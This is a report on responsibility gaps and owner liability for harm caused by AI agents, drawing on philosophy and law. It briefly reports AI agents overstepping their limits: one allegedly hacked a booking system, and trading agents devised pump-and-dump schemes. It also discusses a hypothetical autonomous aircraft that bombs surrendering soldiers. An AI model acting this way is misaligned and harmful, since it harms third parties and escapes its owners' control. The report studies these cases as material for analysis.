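# Responsibility gaps in automated systems, and whether owners can bear liability for catastrophic AI harm

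## What is a responsibility gap, and why might an owner be unable to fill it?

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person or organisation responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, credit the philosopher Andreas Matthias with first applying the term to autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow with extending it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Matthias worried that when a machine keeps learning, nobody has enough control over it to deserve blame for what it does. The usual practical reply is that the owner should answer for the machine anyway, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite. This reply is harder to defend when the owner is a company that cannot fully predict how its product will behave, and when compensation for the harm would exceed the company's assets.

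Suppose a refrigeration firm with assets of about $20 million runs an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with access to real accounts and equipment. The agent manages the cooling of several hundred warehouses, and the firm has told it to lower the electricity bills. It shuts compressors down when power is expensive and restarts them when the price falls. One hot evening it restarts all of them within a few seconds. The surge trips a substation, forty thousand homes lose power overnight, and a man who depends on an oxygen machine dies. Nobody at the firm ordered a simultaneous restart, and nobody had imagined one, since the firm had tested the agent on one warehouse at a time. The claims come to $300 million.

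The blackout raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is who should be held responsible: the refrigeration firm, the developer of the model inside the agent, the warehouse operators who signed up for the service, or nobody. The second is whether the dead man's family must prove that the responsible party was careless, or only that its system caused the outage. The third is whether that party can pay $300 million. Even if the refrigeration firm admitted full responsibility, it could not pay most of that sum.

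Small cases of this sort have begun to occur. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer, whose loss almost anyone could have afforded to compensate.

### Responsibility and liability

Lauwaert and Oimann use a laboratory accident to distinguish several kinds of responsibility. A scientist carrying a tube of toxin gets a fly in her eye and stumbles; the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible for the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that blame or punishment would be fitting, whether or not anyone punished her. She also has role responsibilities, the duties that come with her job, such as checking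 the tubes for cracks. The responsibility gap concerns only moral responsibility. The people who built and installed the refrigeration agent helped to cause the blackout, and they had duties, but it is unclear whether any of them can fairly be blamed.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about two conditions for responsibility. The control condition requires that a person be able to influence an outcome before anyone holds her responsible for it. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes the scholarly worry that the best AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so perhaps nobody satisfies either condition when one of them does harm. But Lauwaert and Oimann point out that a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is responsible even if she had never heard of the rule,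 because drivers have a duty to know it. The refrigeration firm did not know that its agent would restart every compressor at once, but the family's lawyer would start by arguing that it should have tested more than one warehouse.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. A negligence claim requires proof of fault, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, while a strict liability claim does not. The choice between them could decide the blackout case, since everybody may have been reasonably careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system.

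Legal writers also describe gaps, but they define them differently. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) uses "responsibility gap" for the strain that arises when a highly autonomous object causes harm and cannot itself be liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says that recent European reforms recognize a "structural liability gap", which consists largely of evidentiary and procedural obstacles for claimants. Either gap can exist even when a human deserves blame.

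Liability has two main purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to someone else. Deterrence gives a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to spend money on preventing them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* bases its case for making AI companies pay on deterrence, arguing that people who do not bear the cost of their risks feel freer to take them. A policy can serve one purpose without the other. A state fund could compensate the dead man's family in full without giving the refrigeration firm any reason to test its agent better. A fine paid to the treasury would give the firm that reason but leave the family uncompensated.

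*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats ownership as a bundle of rights over a thing, usually including the power to transfer, modify or destroy it, and the owner of an AI as the party to whom others can address a complaint. Several parties may each hold part of the bundle for an AI. Axios lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task, and adds that open-source models make the division even harder. In what follows, an owner is a company that develops, deploys or holds an AI system and profits from it. The developer is the company that made the model, and the deployer, like the refrigeration firm, is the company that put it to work. Sometimes there may be no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* expects it to become common for an agent to keep operating after its owner dies, or for its controllers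 to hide behind shell companies.

### No one to blame, or no one who can pay

A responsibility gap exists when nobody is responsible for a harm. This differs from a case where the responsible party has no money, although the victims may notice little difference. Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish it from cases where someone is responsible but hard to identify. When someone steps in chewing gum, the person who dropped it is to blame but left long ago. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, many people had contributed, from the crew member who slept while the doors stood open to the ship's designers, and it was hard to work out each one's share. Somebody was to blame in both cases, but in a true responsibility gap even a better investigation would find nobody.

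An owner's inability to pay is a separate problem from a responsibility gap, and either can occur without the other. Suppose that, before the blackout, an engineer had warned of a simultaneous restart and her manager told her to forget it. Someone is then to blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but the family still faces a firm that can meet only about a fifteenth of the claims. Tracing the blame more exactly would not help the victims. Now suppose instead that nobody could have foreseen the restart, but strict liability applies and the deployer is one of the richest companies in the world. Everybody gets paid, but a philosopher may still see a responsibility gap, and the payment doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong.

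### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on owners runs as follows.

1. Automated systems will cause harms that no human intended.
2. Society assigns these harms to the owners of the systems.
3. Owners cannot foresee or supervise what their systems do well enough to prevent the harms.
4. Owners cannot pay for the largest harms.
5. Victims or the public therefore bear the loss, and owners take too little care.

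In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain why they expect AI agents to cause harm that nobody intended. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so an agent makes countless decisions that no human conceives, reviews or approves. Its goals emerge from a mixture of several rounds of training, prompts and accumulated memories, which no human fully controls or observes. They cite research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks discovered pump-and-dump schemes (driving a price up in order to sell at the top) that nobody had asked for. Arbel and colleagues also expect some people to use AIs for fraud and others to cause accidents through negligence. In those cases a person is at fault, though it may not be possible to trace them.

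Owners currently answer for harm caused by AI systems because the law treats those systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* compares them to dogs, which can injure people but are also objects in law, so a claim has to be made against a person such as an owner, manufacturer or user. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, takes the same position in a non-binding statement on AI harms. According to a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, the statement focuses on human decisions about the system, including the decision to test it, because AI is not a legal person.

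Arbel and colleagues compare the owner of an AI agent to Wal-Mart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can screen its staff, but it will often lack the information to spot a murderer, and it cannot practicably watch every employee constantly. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent will often not know the system's true goals or be able to predict the decisions that follow from them, and checking every decision would cancel out the benefit of having an agent. The law can punish the Wal-Mart employee as well as Wal-Mart, but an AI agent has no legal standing of its own, so the law can target only the owner.

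If an owner could not have prevented a harm, it seems unfair to blame the owner, and even the threat of heavy damages could not have led the owner to prevent it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also warns that an owner might escape liability by arguing that it neither directly controlled nor foresaw the particular decision, and so keep the profits while third parties bear the risk.

An owner may also be unable to fill the gap because it lacks the money. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof. This report uses "catastrophic harm" to mean harm so large that it may exceed what one company can pay, although some bills set much lower thresholds. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an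 estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to deploy a worse virus. He concludes that victims absorb whatever the firm cannot pay, and that the firm has no financial incentive to guard against that part of the loss.

That conclusion is in tension with the claim about foresight. If owners could do nothing to prevent harm, it would hardly matter that they took too little care. The argument is consistent only if it is read more modestly, to mean that owners can lower the risk but cannot remove it. The refrigeration firm could have tested ten warehouses together, or limited how many compressors the agent could start in a minute, without knowing exactly what it was guarding against. On this reading, firms will take fewer such precautions than they would if they had to pay for all the damage.

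The argument joins two mostly separate literatures. Its claims about control and foresight come from the philosophy of responsibility, where Lauwaert and Oimann, for instance, explicitly set legal liability aside. The economics of liability provides the claims about payment and care, but catastrophe is a recent topic even there. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that earlier research on AI liability, with one exception, had largely ignored it.

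Arbel and colleagues come close to connecting the responsibility gap with the owner's inability to pay. They argue that the humans behind an AI may be judgment-proof, may be unable to predict its decisions and cannot practicably monitor them all. But they treat insolvency as a practical obstacle, like a defendant's death or residence abroad, and what they call the deeper problem remains when the defendant is solvent. Friedman starts from losses that no firm could pay and leaves open which rule should make a firm liable. Together, the two texts supply nearly all of the argument.

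### Where the objections fall

Most of the objections dispute, for different reasons, the claim that owners cannot foresee or supervise enough. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that the claim is factually wrong because, in business use, the deployer typically has decisive control over the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and over how problems are escalated to a human.

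Lauwaert and Oimann accept that control may be missing, but they deny that this excuses anyone. Their example is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he knowingly took the risk when he got in. The two accept that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences were unforeseeable. Kiener thinks "gap" is the wrong description and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

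Herbosch (2025) makes a legal version of the objection in *Liability for AI Agents*, using the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law to handle. Similarly, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court may infer fault from the fact that an autonomous car ran a red light, without having to examine the software.

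Other critics would change the rule that only owners are liable. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which has its own assets and can be a defendant. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, mentions a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

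*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports an older view, from research on ordinary accidents, that challenges the claim that owners cannot pay. On this view, developers should be liable because they can absorb or spread a loss better than others can. Two other proposals accept that a single owner may run out of money, but deny that the victims or the public must then bear the loss and that owners will be careless. The first is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that premiums which track risk make a firm pay for its expected losses in advance, in instalments, even if it could never have paid the damages afterwards. The second is Friedman's own proposal, under which the other AI companies would together cover whatever the responsible one could not, and so would have a reason to monitor each other.

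## Why might no one be responsible for what a learning machine does?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias uses the example of a candle to show that responsibility for a machine normally depends on control. Someone who burns a house down while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine's manual describes what it will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. When the machine does something the manual did not describe, the operator had no control over it, so responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

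Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when a machine learns while it works. Set out in order, his reasoning is this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only for what she could control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is operating.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
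4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
5. Society must give up such machines or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

He calls giving them up "not a realistic option", since simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration.

### Machines that learn while they work

Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, the radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. After crossing some ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to judge similar ground later. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator did not command it to go there.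 The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars.

In another of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. In another, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Sony built the dog and the parents switched it on, but neither had any reason to expect it to gallop.

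A fourth example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, supports the argument less well. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy patients. They knew about these false alarms and chose them as the lesser evil, so they may have a good justification, but they can hardly claim they didn't know. The example does show why supervision may be unavailable, because the program is meant for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist to check its diagnoses.

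Matthias supports the claim that makers lose control with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only give it test inputs and check the outputs. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, and it may keep learning after it goes into use. Errors are then part of how it works, and earlier tests may no longer describe its behavior. In genetic programming, simulated variation and selection produce the program itself. Finally, an autonomous agent may act where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may learn of a fault only much later.

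A human supervisor cannot always make up for this loss. The machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or it may handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, like the controller of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. Anyone watching the refrigeration agent would have noticed the simultaneous restart only after it had happened.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this accident" to "nobody is responsible for it". The elevator company knows that its product will sometimes make mistakes, and it may know how often. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, because a statistic about most elevators doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't make a mistake. But in another footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if it did not properly advertise the dangers. His gap therefore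 covers the particular accident, and the manufacturer can still be criticized for deciding to sell the machine. Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy, who takes a known risk by getting into the car, shows how hard it is to separate responsibility for an accident from responsibility for the decision to risk it.

### Autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies should do without the machines, the option Matthias thought unrealistic. Sparrow says that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, a court also cannot prosecute a war crime if it cannot identify a culprit. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can fairly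 answer, but he objects to weapons that would typically cause deaths of this kind.

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. It made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame.

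The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who deployed it anyway took over the responsibility. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

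The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since he sent the weapon into battle knowing that it might go wrong. Armies already hold an officer who orders shelling responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks the comparison fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer for those actions becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

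The remaining candidate is the machine itself. To hold it morally responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and on Sparrow's view punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

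Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children act too independently for their commanders to fully control them, but they don't understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this middle position for the foreseeable future. Deploying them would then be unfair either to the people they kill, who are owed someone to hold responsible for their deaths, or to the officer blamed for something he could not control. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts the requirement would last, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam communication links, and an army that keeps humans involved will be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

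Sparrow's treatment of the commander raises a problem for Matthias. If a weapon were merely unpredictable, Sparrow would be inclined to hold the commander responsible, as with artillery. Matthias's elevator and robot dog look merely unpredictable, because nobody can say exactly what they will do, but someone chose to put them into use. Sparrow excuses the commander because he thinks the machine also makes a choice of its own, though he admits that he cannot fully explain what this involves. He also grants that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons. His conclusion therefore depends on machines that did not yet exist, and on a view of machine choice that many readers will not share.

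### The wish to punish someone

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the difficulty about punishment the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots, but a similar difficulty could follow a death caused by a self-driving car. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* addresses such everyday cases. When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, the driver deserves blame, pays compensation and goes to jail. If a robot causes the injury, blame, compensation and punishment may fall on different parties, or on no one.

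Danaher defines a retribution gap as a mismatch between people's desire to punish a culprit and the absence of anyone who deserves punishment. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley which suggest that people punish according to how blameworthy an offender is, even when they claim to care mainly about deterrence. As robots do more work, they will cause more injuries, and people will look for culprits. The robots will probably lack the beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons that blame requires. Their makers will often be poor targets for blame too. Retributive blame, as Danaher understands it, requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so a company could be careless enough to owe damages without anyone there deserving punishment. And if a large team built the robot, each member's share of the blame may be very small compared with the harm.

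Someone who believes in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody has escaped a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone and nobody deserves it. They may find a scapegoat, or they may lose trust in the courts and turn to vigilantism. He adds that opponents of retribution could see an opportunity, since the public might become more willing to consider other approaches to crime.

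*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by challenging the desire for retribution itself. It treats the intuitions behind that desire as deontological, meaning that they concern what is right or wrong whatever the consequences, and argues that we should be less confident in such intuitions. Even if the argument succeeds, scapegoating remains a danger, because people may still want someone to punish.

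Danaher discusses two ways to supply a target for blame. One is to let people blame the robot. A 2006 study by Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Danaher warns that companies could exploit these tendencies by designing robots that draw blame away from the company. The other is to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. This might encourage caution, and managers would know the rule in advance. But the doctrine has a troubling precedent. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for war crimes committed by his troops, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

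### Four kinds of gap

After a harm, people want punishment, but they may also want an explanation or some assurance that those in charge will do better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore divide the responsibility gap into four and argue that Matthias and Sparrow dealt with only one.

A *culpability gap* occurs when nobody deserves blame for a wrong. It can arise because a system is unpredictable or opaque, or because so many parties contribute to what it does. A car with an automated driving system may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, a machine-learning supplier, data from thousands of other drivers and several public agencies. A crash may be avoidable in principle even though none of these parties could reasonably have predicted or prevented it alone.

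A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own actions to those affected. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why she reached it. One cause is that even the system's designers may only partly understand it. Another is that companies often have commercial reasons not to tell users how their products work.

The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe explanations to the public as well as to individuals. Welfare offices used to rely on case managers who met claimants and had considerable discretion. When software takes over the case managers' decisions, much of that discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for American states who could not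 or would not explain failures in the benefit systems.

The *active responsibility gap* arises before any accident, when the people who design, manage or use a system don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm from it, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil that duty. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her whole job is to give the public a convenient product, and that its effects on privacy are someone else's concern. A soldier may know that he must use a weapon lawfully but lack the training or courage to resist pressure from his superiors.

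None of these gaps requires a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce them with much simpler technology. They also call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who treat the gap as new and intractable. The label is too strong for Matthias, because he ends by calling for moral practice and legislation to address the gap.

### The problem of many hands

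Large organisations raised similar difficulties long before learning machines did. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster is a good example of this "problem of many hands".

Finding the right people is part of the difficulty, but even a thorough investigation may not resolve it. In 2010 an explosion on a rig operated by BP in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that in disasters like this, we could blame everyone in proportion to their mistakes and the harm would still be greater than the sum of their faults. For example, a worker who skips a safety check has done something wrong, but not something as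 bad as an oil spill.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, nevertheless thinks that people in organisations are excused too easily. One excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing, but if that excuses one employee, it excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is left to blame. Another is ignorance. Thompson thinks an executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's mistake without having foreseen it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This standard is much stricter than the one Matthias applies to the elevator company, which he excuses because it could not predict one particular wait.

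The problem of many hands is distinct from a gap caused by machine learning, because either can occur without the other. If a single inventor designs, trains, owns and operates a robot dog, there is nobody else to share the blame. But if the dog learns to gallop and injures a child, Matthias's question remains, because the inventor may not have been able to foresee or control the galloping. If instead a thousand people contribute to a simple program whose every line they can read, learning plays no part in any harm it causes, but the blame may still be spread too thinly to match the harm.

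Thompson proposes appointing particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, who could be blamed if they neglected the task. This could help with a program that a thousand people wrote, but it would help less with a system whose behaviour even the monitors could not predict. AI companies are likely to face both problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that AI creates new versions of the problem of many hands, and that its opacity makes it even harder for any one person to meet the usual conditions for blame.

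### What money can repair

Compensation is the easiest part of the problem to solve, because a victim can receive money even if nobody was at fault. Danaher mentions strict liability and also vicarious liability, which holds one party liable for what another does. A social insurance fund could pay victims without any defendant. Matthias had already noted that taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame. Victims can also be paid before blame is settled. Thompson wrote in 2014 that the US government had made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims of the oil spill, even though investigators and courts had not yet fully settled which companies and individuals were responsible.

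If a fund paid every claim after the blackout, the family of the man who died might still want someone to be punished. A fine might not satisfy them either. Danaher recalls that after the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not content with penalties for the banks. Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers is harder, because he thinks their families are owed a responsible person and that person's reasons, and an army could pay them generously without being able to name anyone responsible.

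Compensation is also a poor substitute for an explanation. A hospital could compensate a patient for a false diagnosis even if the doctor could not say how the system reached it. A state could repay every claimant who wrongly lost benefits without finding out what went wrong. The state could also pay for software that is easier to interpret, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that this may not be enough, because some systems may be understandable only afterwards and only to a few experts.

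The active responsibility gap is different because the prospect of paying damages could help, even though the payment itself comes too late. A company that expects to owe damages has a reason to train its staff and make someone responsible for safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that this reason is always strong enough, because some companies can easily afford any fine and liability does not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. They also fear that schemes that compensate victims regardless of fault may draw attention away from prevention. The refrigeration firm, unlike a company that can afford any fine, has too little to lose for the largest claims to make it more careful.

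## Can responsibility always be traced to a person or a company?

Matthias and Sparrow ask who controlled the machine when it did harm. Most of their critics look at the earlier decision to use it. At the refrigeration firm, somebody put the agent in charge of several hundred warehouses after testing it on one, though nobody chose the simultaneous restart. If the decision to deploy the agent deserves blame, someone may be responsible for the harm even though nobody controlled what followed.

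### Deployment as the responsible act

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a simple version of this reply. When a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person, the death still depends on a human decision, because it would not have happened if nobody had pressed the start button. This shows that the commander is causally responsible, but whether she deserves blame also depends on what she knew, or should have known, when she activated the weapon.

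In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't stop if they knew the risk beforehand. They imagine an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Most people would hold the officer responsible, because he knew that this kind of harm might happen and that he would be unable to stop it. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot know when or where it will go wrong, but the kinds of accident that can happen are limited, such as a weapon killing civilians or a car hitting a cyclist. A user who doesn't know about these risks has failed in her duty to find out.

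On this view, responsibility is easy to trace in many real cases. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. It told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall wrote those answers, but anyone who launches a chatbot to explain the law should expect it to get the law wrong sometimes.

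Some philosophers go further and argue that the commander does have control. On one account, she controls an outcome if it would follow from her order in all similar situations and would not happen without the order. This account may fit a weapon that reliably attacks whatever it finds in the area where she sends it. It fits the refrigeration agent less well, because on most evenings the agent would have cooled the same warehouses without tripping anything.

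A different objection is that knowing something could go wrong is not enough for blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a traveller knows she might be mugged on holiday, but she isn't responsible for the mugging if she takes due care. This example is imperfect because the traveller mainly risks her own safety and the mugger can be blamed. A better example is a healthy driver who faints for the first time and hits a cyclist. She knew that drivers occasionally faint, just as the driver with epilepsy knew he might have a seizure, but she seems less blameworthy because her risk was much smaller and she had no special reason to expect it. So someone who deploys a risky system deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable, either because it was too large or because they could easily have reduced it.

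According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say that if a machine is safe enough for its risk to be reasonable, the harms that remain are accidents for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong. But this reply applies only if somebody has done wrong, and a machine does not know that it is doing wrong, while a firm that took every reasonable precaution has not done wrong.

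Luck poses another problem. Suppose a second refrigeration firm ran the same agent after the same single test, but its local substation withstood the surge. Both firms made the same decision. If they are blamed for that decision, they deserve equal blame, and the man's death does not increase the first firm's share. If the first firm deserves more blame, it is because of something neither firm controlled. Lauwaert and Oimann would let the outcome count, because they think people who take a risk accept that others may punish them if the harm occurs. Matthias could instead say that both firms are to blame for poor testing, but that nobody is to blame for the death.

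Other critics rely less on the decision to deploy. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise them, Peter Königs argues that it is unclear whether responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally, while Daniel Tigard argues that existing practices of responsibility can adapt to new technology. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term "deflationist" for the view that gaps are not a real problem because existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. It also credits Tigard with a forward-looking idea of responsibility, which is more about correcting a fault than blaming someone for it. The refrigeration firm could certainly be responsible for fixing its agent, whether or not it deserved blame for the blackout.

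### Taking responsibility in advance

Another reply is that someone can agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, including accidents nobody can imagine yet. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should write such a "blank check" for the autonomous weapons under her command. She would accept this responsibility in return for the prestige of high office. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the idea scapegoating, because it means blaming the most senior person when nobody deserves blame. They add that it doesn't transfer well to self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office.

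Such a promise would work like a loan guarantee. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he stops paying, she owes the bank the money, and the bank can criticise her if she refuses to pay. But it can't reasonably blame her for his missed payments. Similarly, the chief executive of the refrigeration firm could sign a promise to answer for the agent. The dead man's family could then demand compensation from her, and blame her if she broke her word. But the promise wouldn't make her any more to blame for the blackout, because that depends on what she knew and did before it happened.

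Consent cannot make an innocent person guilty, so the blank check can't be defended by saying that its signer agreed to be blamed as well as to pay. Her consent does mean she could not complain that the punishment took her by surprise. But if a volunteer offered to serve a murderer's prison sentence, nobody would think the volunteer deserved it, however sincere the offer was.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some gaps are real, and he rejects Champagne and Tonkens's idea of accepting liability to blame and punishment. He argues instead that people can become *answerable* for an AI system's harms by declaring that they are, much as people can give permission by consenting. They can do this even after the harm has happened.

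Being answerable involves more than paying. If the chief executive made herself answerable, the family could expect her to meet them, explain what the firm had done and perhaps apologise, without anyone assuming she was guilty. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions a related proposal by Goetze, who bases vicarious responsibility on a person's moral entanglement with a system. A parent who apologises for a window her child broke is in a similar position.

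These proposals could reduce the moral accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, though the chief executive can explain the restart only if her engineers can. They do much less to reduce the culpability gap. They also depend on someone making the promise, and an executive whose employer forces her to sign one hasn't freely taken responsibility. Finally, a promise to pay is limited by the finances of whoever makes it, and the refrigeration firm could not honour a blank check for the blackout.

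### The company as an agent

Perhaps the company itself did wrong, rather than any individual in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between good and bad options, can understand and judge those options, and has enough control to choose between them. A company with settled procedures for gathering evidence and making decisions may meet these conditions even when no single employee does.

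A company can reach a decision that most of the people making it oppose. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release the refrigeration agent, and the firm's policy is to release it only if the testing was adequate and the emergency shutdown works. Anna believes both. Ben trusts the testing but not the shutdown, and Carla trusts the shutdown but not the testing, so Ben and Carla oppose the release. But if the managers vote on each question separately, each passes two to one, and the firm releases the agent even though only Anna accepts both judgements. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

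If the agent then causes a blackout, Anna can say she made an honest mistake, and Ben and Carla can say they were against the release. Pettit fears that cases like this produce a shortfall of responsibility, partly because individuals may not know, through no fault of their own, how their contributions affect what the company does. He would fill the shortfall by holding the company responsible. Otherwise, he argues, people could set up companies to do harm without answering for it. Blaming the company could also encourage its shareholders to watch its managers more closely.

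Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject this reasoning. They mainly argue against the idea that AI systems could be responsible because companies are, but most of their objections concern companies themselves. They deny that a bad event creates an amount of responsibility that must be assigned to someone. People who set up a company to do harm are already responsible for that decision. Punishing the whole company may well deter wrongdoing, but it also hurts people who took no part in it, such as cleaners and shareholders, which they regard as unjust collective punishment.

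Bhargava and Velasquez present defenders of corporate responsibility with a dilemma. If the employees who brought about a harm are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it can act only through people and could not refuse to do what they decided. Bhargava and Velasquez compare it to someone whose brain a neuroscientist has altered so that she must commit a crime. If none of the employees is to blame, it still doesn't follow that the company is, just as a museum visitor isn't responsible for a vandalized painting merely because she is capable of vandalism.

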